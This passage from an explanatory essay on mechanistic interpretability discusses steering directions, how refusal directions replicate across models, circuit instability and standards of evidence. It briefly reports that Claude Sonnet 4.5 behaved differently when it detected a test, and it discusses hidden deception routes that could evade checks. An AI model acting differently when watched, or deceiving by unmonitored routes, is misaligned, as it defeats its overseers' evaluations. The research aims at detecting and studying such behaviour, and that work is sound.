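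These correlations are partly a floor effect, since steering almost never works for concepts with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ near zero. Among concepts above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8b and Gemma 2 2B but stayed at 0.84 or higher in three other models. Two families also broke the pattern. The family about odd and even numbers had an $A_{\text{lin}}$ of 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003 because the direction didn't point towards the word "odd". The gender direction did point towards "she", but the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4, and steering added only 0.012.

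The measure's predictions are fairly narrow. It is high when an activation already favours the right word, so adding the direction can raise that word's score without much help from later layers. This kind of steering needn't change the information the model uses to compute its answer. A trained linear classifier could separate the answers with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, yet steering in early layers had no effect. Function vectors show the opposite pattern and work much better when added early than late, probably because they start a task that later layers must carry out, whereas Billa's vectors push towards one particular answer.

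So Billa's results show that success with one concept is poor evidence about another whose $A_{\text{lin}}$ is much lower, and the study gives a cheap way to check. They say less about refusal, which isn't a single-token answer and which researchers can steer from middle layers. (The study is a preprint by one author, and its main experiments all use answers that are one token long.)

Differences in how steerable concepts are carry over between models. $A_{\text{lin}}$ measured in Gemma 2 2B predicted how well steering would work in Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, almost as well as $A_{\text{lin}}$ measured in those models did. Someone could therefore use a small model to find concepts that are likely to be steerable in a larger one, although each model would still need its own steering vectors.

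### Thirteen successes

Arditi and colleagues found an effective refusal direction in all 13 models they tested. If we treat the models as independent random draws from some population, we can work out how low the success rate in that population could plausibly be. With a true success rate of *p*, the chance of *n* successes in *n* trials is $p^n$. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

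$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| What counts as a trial | Successes | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 of 1 | 5% |
| The five model families | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| The 13 models | 13 of 13 | 79% |

A single success rules out very little. It would take 59 successes in a row to push the bound to 95 per cent.

The 13 models aren't independent, because models in the same family share much of their architecture, data and training. Counting families instead of models is more cautious, but families aren't independent either. Their developers use similar transformers, train on overlapping web text, and borrow one another's methods for teaching models to refuse.

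Neither the models nor the families are a random sample. Researchers use models with public weights that fit on their hardware, and nobody has a list of all the models they want to draw conclusions about. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, adds that even the full set of existing models is not a representative sample of possible ones, since companies and laboratories build models for their own purposes. The bounds are therefore best read as the most the counts could show under favourable assumptions, and they can't support a claim about the largest closed models. Joad and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

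Researchers found a mediator of refusal in all 13 models, but nobody traced a circuit in all of them, so the results don't show that the same circuit produces refusals in each. Where researchers have looked further, they have found differences between models. For example, refusal in Llama seems to depend on broader moral content, and function vectors were selective for their task in Llama but not in Qwen.

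### The universality hypothesis

There are good reasons to expect some circuits to recur across models. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the *universality hypothesis*, that different networks develop similar features and circuits. In a passage Trott quotes, they write that if the hypothesis is true in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features that recur across models. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models separately and hope that those models stop changing.

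The best evidence that a finding in one language model can hold in others comes from induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and relative depths, and always in combination with heads that attend to the previous token. Trott suggests that this is because the operation works directly on tokens, the units every language model processes, and because it helps with next-token prediction, the task developers train them all to do. Neither reason applies as strongly to refusal, which developers mostly add in later training, each with their own rules and examples.

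Other circuits have also been found in more than one model. Merullo and others (2024) found the indirect-object circuit in a larger GPT-2 model, which reuses much of it for a task about the colours of objects. According to Trott, a 2024 study by Tigges and others followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes and found that the circuits developed on broadly similar schedules.

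To say that two models have "the same" circuit, one has to specify in what respect. Trott lists five:

- function, meaning that the components do the same job
- position, such as the same layer or the same relative depth
- development, meaning that the components appear at the same stage of training
- relations to other components
- configuration, meaning that the components occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations

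Trott compared attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token across four sizes of Pythia, using nine versions of each size. Versions of the same size had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which determine things like the starting weights. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about two billion tokens of training. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their positions varied much more. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that they serve the same function.

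*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar split for a more demanding skill, working out the meaning of ambiguous words. Versions of the smallest Pythia model learned the skill along very similar curves, but the layer containing the important heads varied. A diagram of the circuit in one version would therefore show the wrong heads for another, even though both had the same architecture and training text. Claims about what a circuit does seem to apply across models better than claims about which components do it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) tries to make such comparisons precise, with general definitions of when circuits are equivalent and when they are stable.

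### What two models have to share

Causal inference has a theory of when an experimental result from one population holds in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this *transportability*. In their opening example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the effects measured at each age *z* and weight them by New York's ages:

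$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here *do*(*x*) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to *x*, and the asterisk marks the new population.

The same formula applies to a single model on new prompts. Suppose that adding a direction makes the model refuse 90 per cent of short requests and 40 per cent of long ones. On a test set with 80 per cent short requests, the overall refusal rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. On a set with 20 per cent short requests, the same model's rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

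This correction works only if the effect changes because of length, or because of something that varies with length in the same way in both sets. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example that replaces age with language skill, which doesn't influence the treatment's effect but tends to reflect age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, people with equal skill in the two cities differ in age, so the effects measured at each skill level in one city don't apply in the other. Similarly, long requests in the original set might be harder to steer only because they happened to be technical.

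Pearl and Bareinboim work out which differences between two populations matter by drawing a causal diagram that both share and marking every variable whose mechanism might differ. A difference in how people respond to the treatment matters, but a difference in how they normally come to be treated doesn't, because the experimenter sets the treatment directly. For example, if old people in Los Angeles seek treatment more often than those in New York, that doesn't affect the result of a randomised trial.

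In a language model, the "treatment" is how far the activation extends along the direction. The components that write to the direction determine how that amount normally arises, and the components that read from it determine the response. The table applies the theory to two models, each with its own refusal direction.

| Claim to carry over | What the models must have in common |
|---|---|
| Adding a typical amount of the direction causes refusals | How later components respond to the direction, given the rest of the activation |
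| The models refuse the same requests when nobody edits them | Also which requests produce a large amount along the direction |
| The same circuit produces these refusals | Also how earlier components compute that amount, and by which paths later ones use it |

Networks A, B and C from the earlier example all respond to *d* in the same way, so any result of adding or removing *d* in one holds in the others. But only A and C give the same outputs without an edit, and all three compute the value on *d* differently. So when a steering result replicates in a new model, it is evidence that the models respond similarly to their directions, but almost no evidence about the components that write those directions.

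The theory also requires more knowledge than researchers usually have. The diagram stays the same for new prompts in the same model because the weights do. For two different models, researchers must first establish which quantities correspond and that the same diagram fits both, but much of that is what they are comparing circuits to find out. If every mechanism in the diagram might differ, the theory gives no grounds for carrying over any experimental result. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether criteria like these can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on.

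## What evidence a circuit claim needs, and when a direction is enough

Comparing circuits in two models makes sense only if researchers can reliably find the circuit in one. To search for a circuit, they have to choose a baseline, a measure of the behaviour and a rule for how much of the model to keep. Two researchers may reasonably choose differently. If those choices change which circuit they find, a circuit claim isn't automatically better evidence than a direction.

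### How much a circuit depends on the settings

Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint that covers only one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, the indirect-object task. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two analysts with the same software would file compatible accounts. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and took every option from published code, including ways of scoring edges, values for the parts outside the circuit, ways of corrupting the prompts, and measures of the circuit's performance.

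This gave 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of them, no circuit reached the required threshold, which left 7,561. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it and how many components it uses, such as "early layers, distributed". If $n_c$ of *N* analyses lead to statement *c*, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

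For example, if six of ten analyses lead to "early" and four to "late", *F* is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53 per cent. Mahale found an *F* of 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, which applied to 41.1 per cent of circuits, was that the behaviour was mainly in early layers and many components. The next most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it was in late layers and few components. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined edges.

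These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, the two share only 0.1 per cent of their combined edges. Given the sizes Mahale reports, the difference in size alone limits the overlap to 4 per cent or less in about 47 per cent of pairs. The low median is therefore poor evidence that different settings pick out different components. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and these got about half the prompts right, so a researcher who required faithfulness would have rejected them.

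Mahale reports how circuit size affects the disagreement rate. Among pairs of circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1 per cent led to different statements about which layers dominate, with size left out of the statements. The figure was 38.2 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes, so the searches find something real. But the 27.1 per cent includes circuits with 5,000 edges or more, which all led to the same statement, probably because circuits that large include most of the model's components. Among circuits with 100 to 2,000 edges, 43 to 58 per cent of pairs of equal size led to different statements about the layers, the number of components or both.

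Standardising one setting leaves most of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only analyses that used the same performance measure, the overall disagreement fell from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent. Fixing any other single setting lowered it by at most about 3 percentage points.

Mahale tested whether the circuits were different descriptions of one mechanism by comparing which prompts each got right. Two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, about as often as they would if their errors were unrelated, and this was true at every size. This is evidence against a single mechanism, although two circuits could fail on different prompts and still work the same way on the prompts both get right.

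### Several explanations can fit

Poor settings may cause some of this instability, but better settings might not remove it. Mahale reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) concluded that a behaviour can have more than one explanation that meets the field's own criteria. In the earlier model with two identical subcircuits, for example, two researchers could each publish a different subcircuit and both pass the faithfulness test.

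Researchers have had such a dispute over small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, like the quaternions in the register experiment. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly correct, but that their methods made direct comparison impossible.

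The problem gets worse if researchers can freely choose how to match an explanation to the network. In *causal abstraction*, the approach behind DAS, they match each variable in a proposed algorithm to some part of the network's activations and test the match by editing that part. Lan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Sutter and colleagues (2025), which suggests that this test can become too permissive to be informative.

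Suppose a layer holds two bits, *a* and *b*, without combining them, and a later layer outputs 1 only if both are 1. A researcher who can use any map from the earlier layer's state to a variable can define "both", which is true for the state (1, 1) and false for the other three. The network outputs 1 when the researcher sets "both" to true by replacing the state with (1, 1), and 0 when the researcher sets it to false by replacing the state with (0, 0). Every intervention succeeds, even though only the map combined the bits. Researchers therefore have to limit what the map may compute and justify that limit.

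Lin and Liu (2026) make this complaint more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. A validation metric measures what changed after an intervention, but concluding that a particular mechanism caused the change requires further assumptions. For example, a large patching effect is evidence for a pathway only if the patch didn't activate a dormant one, and a high DAS score is evidence for a variable only if the training didn't find a spurious match.

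Lin and Liu reviewed ten well-known papers. None had a section listing such assumptions, and eight relied wholly or partly on a validation metric instead. A follow-up on 30 papers again found no such section, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't have seen one in the main text. Lin and Liu are also somewhat unfair to Wang and colleagues, who they say never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues ran a completeness test that looks for such pathways, and they discovered the backup heads themselves. Lin and Liu's basic point still holds, because a validation score can't confirm the assumptions needed to interpret it.

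### Six claims and their tests

Researchers can avoid many of these disputes by stating exactly which claim they are making. The table orders six claims from weakest to strongest. It builds on a scale of weak to strong evidence in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies. It also builds on tests recommended by Lan and colleagues and by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

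| Claim | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable:** activations carry the concept | A probe works on new prompts and beats simple baselines, such as one that uses only the length of the text | The probe fails once prompts match in topic and wording |
| **Steerable:** editing the direction changes the behaviour | The edit works on new prompts, beats random directions of equal length, and has small off-target effects | Random directions work as well, or the edit damages the model generally |
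| **Natural mediator:** the concept affects unedited behaviour through this direction | Swapping in natural values changes the output as predicted, and the label holds where rival labels differ | Copying the whole state there has no effect, or the value follows a different concept |
| **Partial circuit:** certain components write the value and others read it | Disabling the writers, or cutting the edges to the readers, changes the behaviour in unedited runs | The behaviour survives, and no backup components explain why |
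| **Circuit for a stated task** | The circuit is faithful and complete, predicts new successes and failures, and stays much the same under other reasonable settings | A rival circuit with few shared parts passes the same tests, or the predictions fail |
| **General mechanism** | Tests on new kinds of prompts and in other models find the same roles and connections | Another model produces the behaviour in a different way |

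A claim can fail a test without affecting weaker claims. For example, a direction still steers the model even if someone finds a rival circuit. The claim in one row also doesn't guarantee the claims above it, since a circuit can work through several directions or through no direction that anyone has named.

The tests for a mediator include the comparison with the whole state and edits of natural size, because a trained direction can have an inflated effect and an oversized edit can work by an unusual route. Directions from a sparse autoencoder need one more control. The autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly. If a researcher edits a feature and then puts the autoencoder's output back into the model, the change includes the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change:

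$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where *D* holds the feature vectors and *z* and *z′* are the feature strengths before and after the edit. Suppose the activation is (5, 5), the autoencoder reconstructs it as (4, 5), and the edit should subtract (2, 0). Putting back the edited reconstruction gives (2, 5), which changes the first number by 3. With the formula, the result is (3, 5), and only the intended 2 is gone.

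### One direction, tested step by step

An example shows how a claim about a direction differs from a claim about a circuit. Suppose a chat model gives shorter answers to users who are in a hurry. A researcher collects hurried and unhurried messages and computes the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets, taken at the last token before the answer.

A probe recognises hurried messages 95 per cent of the time. Hurried people write shorter messages, so the probe may be detecting length. When the researcher matches hurried and unhurried messages for length, the probe still gets 85 per cent right, so the claim that hurry can be decoded from the model's activations stands.

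**Steering.** On new messages, adding a typical amount of the direction cuts the average answer from 200 words to 110, while random directions of the same length make almost no difference. To measure off-target effects, the researcher uses a specificity score that Barez and colleagues propose:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S, B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S, B')|}$$

Here *s*(*S*, *B*) is the average effect of editing *S* on the target behaviour *B*, and the sum covers *B* and a set of control behaviours. Suppose the target behaviour is answer length, and the edit changes it by 0.9 standard deviations, politeness by 0.2 and accuracy by 0.1. Specificity is then 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. The score depends on the choice of controls. With accuracy as the only control, it would be 0.9/1.0 = 0.9.

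**Mediation.** In unedited runs, answers average 120 words for hurried messages and 200 for otherwise similar unhurried ones. Copying only the amount along the direction from a hurried run into an unhurried one shortens the answer by 50 words. Copying the whole activation shortens it by 60, so the direction's effect isn't inflated. The researcher then tries messages that separate hurry from a wish for brevity. "No rush, but keep it to two sentences" gives a high value along the direction, and "I'm late, but tell me everything" gives a low one. The researcher has to drop the claim about hurry, because the direction mediates the length of answer the user wants.

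Three attention heads contribute most of the value along the direction. Disabling them lengthens the answers to hurried messages from 120 to 165 words, even though the researcher hasn't edited the direction itself. Four later MLPs respond to the value, and cutting the edges from the three heads to these MLPs has nearly the same effect. The researcher can now claim a partial circuit.

**The whole circuit.** The researcher then traces which earlier components supply the heads with information about the request, adds them to the circuit, and holds everything else at its values from unhurried messages. Answers to hurried messages now average 132 words, so the circuit reproduces (200 − 132)/(200 − 120), or 85 per cent, of the difference in length. The heads seem to attend to words such as "short" and "brief". If so, a question about a short-story prize should get a shorter answer than one about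 a crime-story prize. The researcher should write this prediction down before testing it, and revise the account of what the heads do if the prediction fails.

Suppose a colleague repeats the search with a different baseline and finds an equally faithful circuit that has only two of the three heads, plus five new ones. They can settle some of the disagreement by disabling the heads unique to each circuit. If disabling either group alone has little effect but disabling both makes the answers long again, each group can compensate for the loss of the other, and a complete circuit needs both. If the five new heads never matter, the colleague's circuit probably contains unnecessary parts. Until they know, they can safely claim only what the two circuits share.

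Researchers would have to repeat the tests on other kinds of requests and in other models to claim a general mechanism. Successfully steering those models would support only a claim about steering.

### Where the proposed standards disagree

Under most proposals, researchers should intervene on the model, test on new prompts and report failures. The proposals differ in how they treat necessity, off-target effects and conflicts between reasonable analyses.

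Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as faithful if it is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, but acknowledge that redundant pathways often make strict necessity hard to achieve. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a redundant model can use a feature without needing it. A strict necessity test would have rejected GPT-2's Name Mover Heads because backup heads take over when they are removed. Wang and colleagues' minimality test is fairer.

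Even the test of sufficiency has more than one definition. Barez and colleagues divide the circuit's score by the full model's, while many circuit papers first subtract the score of an empty circuit. The same circuit could therefore pass a threshold under one formula and fail it under the other.

Barez and colleagues include specificity in their criteria for causal validity, while Lamsiyah and colleagues mention side effects mainly as a test for control. Lamsiyah and colleagues' approach makes more sense for circuits, since models reuse components. For example, the indirect-object circuit contains induction heads, which also continue repeated text. Disabling them would affect both behaviours, but they would still belong to the circuit. Off-target effects matter much more if someone intends to deploy the edit or claims that a component does nothing else.

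To resolve conflicting analyses, Mahale has the researcher list every defensible combination of settings, run them all, and find the share that leads to the most common conclusion. At the loosest tolerance in the study, that share must be at least 80 per cent, and the indirect-object result reached only 41.1 per cent. A regulator can apply this rule without judging which settings are right. But the rule gives every setting equal weight, and if most of the available methods share a flaw, they can agree on a wrong answer.

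Lin and Liu want researchers to defend their choices instead. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, and explain how the conclusion would change if those assumptions failed. For each core assumption, authors should provide a test or say what result would count against it. These explanations could expose a flaw that many settings share, but the approach relies on reviewers to recognise boilerplate. The proposals fit together quite well, since a paper can report how often its conclusion holds across settings and explain which settings deserve more trust.

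Lan and colleagues think it is too early to fix detailed rules. They list common pitfalls and basic checks, such as running a method on a random model. They also propose a public platform where researchers would post replications and negative results and revise shared guidelines. They warn that passing a checklist can make work seem more rigorous than it is. This worry is reasonable, but general advice to use several kinds of prompts wouldn't have settled the dispute over the colleague's circuit.

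### When a direction is enough

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for *pragmatic interpretability*, which is less concerned with complete explanations. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose tasks that they can measure on today's models and that, if solved, would help make future models safe. They may use any method that works, including methods that ignore the model's internals.

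Under this approach, a direction can be enough if it monitors or steers well, and it can even be the better tool. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes in. A plain difference in means scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a difference in means over sparse autoencoder features. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not fully explain the gap. A pragmatist should also compare the direction with a well-written prompt. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often steers better than methods that edit the model.

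Supporters of *ambitious interpretability*, such as Gao (2025), reply that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. They want explanations that pass strict tests of necessity and sufficiency, though they accept that current tools fall far short of this. Critics of full reverse engineering consider it impractical and worry that it takes resources from safeguards that would help sooner. According to Barez and colleagues, training replacement features for one nine-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours.

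Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic criterion. Success on a proxy task is evidence about other situations only if the method has found something that also matters there, and the proxy task can't establish this alone. They cite sparse autoencoder probes that failed when the data changed. The training data hadn't determined which features would carry over, so good results on similar data didn't show that the probes would fail on different data.

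Their warning is right, but it doesn't make a circuit necessary, because a team that can collect examples from the new situation can test the probe on them. A circuit doesn't guarantee reliability in new situations either, since researchers also test circuits on chosen prompts. A circuit helps only if researchers can use it to predict where the behaviour will change, as they did with the indirect-object circuit on prompts that repeat "Mary".

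One standard example of pragmatic work also needs more evidence than successful steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when its input suggested that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this evaluation awareness, then looked at how the model behaved. Barez and colleagues present this as a useful result that didn't need a full explanation. But if a steered model behaves worse, it may have behaved well before only because it detected a test, or the vector may promote bad behaviour directly. Researchers don't need a whole circuit to tell these explanations apart, but they do need evidence about what the vector changes, including comparisons with other vectors of the same size.

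### Editing facts without locating them

Work on fact editing suggests that people can change a model successfully while misunderstanding where it stores facts. The editing method ROME uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the prompt so that the model no longer produces the fact, then restores one MLP layer's activation at a time to find the layer that best recovers the answer. ROME then edits that layer's weights. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to restore a fact is also the best place to change it, and found that the tracing results didn't predict which layers were good ones to edit.

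Someone who only wants to correct a fact can do so without an accurate account of how the model stores it. The edit may work through an idle pathway of the kind that Makelov and colleagues described.

The early methods, ROME and its successor MEMIT, also damaged the edited models' general abilities. Barez and colleagues report that AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026) have greatly reduced these side effects and made editing more effective. Both draw on findings about how knowledge occupies a limited number of dimensions in activation space. Knowledge of a model's internals therefore did improve editing, but it was knowledge of the shape of the activations, not of a circuit. In their worked example, Barez and colleagues still treat the layer identified by tracing as the place where the association is stored. Hase and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that description even when the edit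 succeeds.

### What depends on the use

How much evidence a user needs depends mostly on how the direction could fail and whether anyone would notice. If the company in the made-up example only wants a button for shorter answers, the steering results are enough, provided it checks for side effects and monitors the button in use. Users would quickly notice answers of the wrong length.

If the company instead wanted to detect hurried users and send them to a human, the same direction would pick out the wrong people. A direction used this way must be labeled correctly, so it has to pass the test that separates hurry from a wish for brevity. Barez and colleagues warn that a monitor or a steering vector can stop working on new kinds of input without raising an error. The evidence therefore has to include regular checks against actual cases, however good the original test was.

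Claims that something is absent need the most evidence. Suppose a team finds a direction for deception, removes it, and sees no deceptive answers in its tests. The model could still deceive by another route on prompts the team didn't try. If deception is rare or appears only outside tests, collecting more examples may not reveal it. A complete circuit would be most valuable for these claims, but current circuits are least adequate for them, since a faithful circuit can leave out backup pathways. Barez and colleagues recommend that a team that has examined only the strongest 10 per cent of connections report finding no deception circuit among those connections, rather than claim that no such circuit exists.
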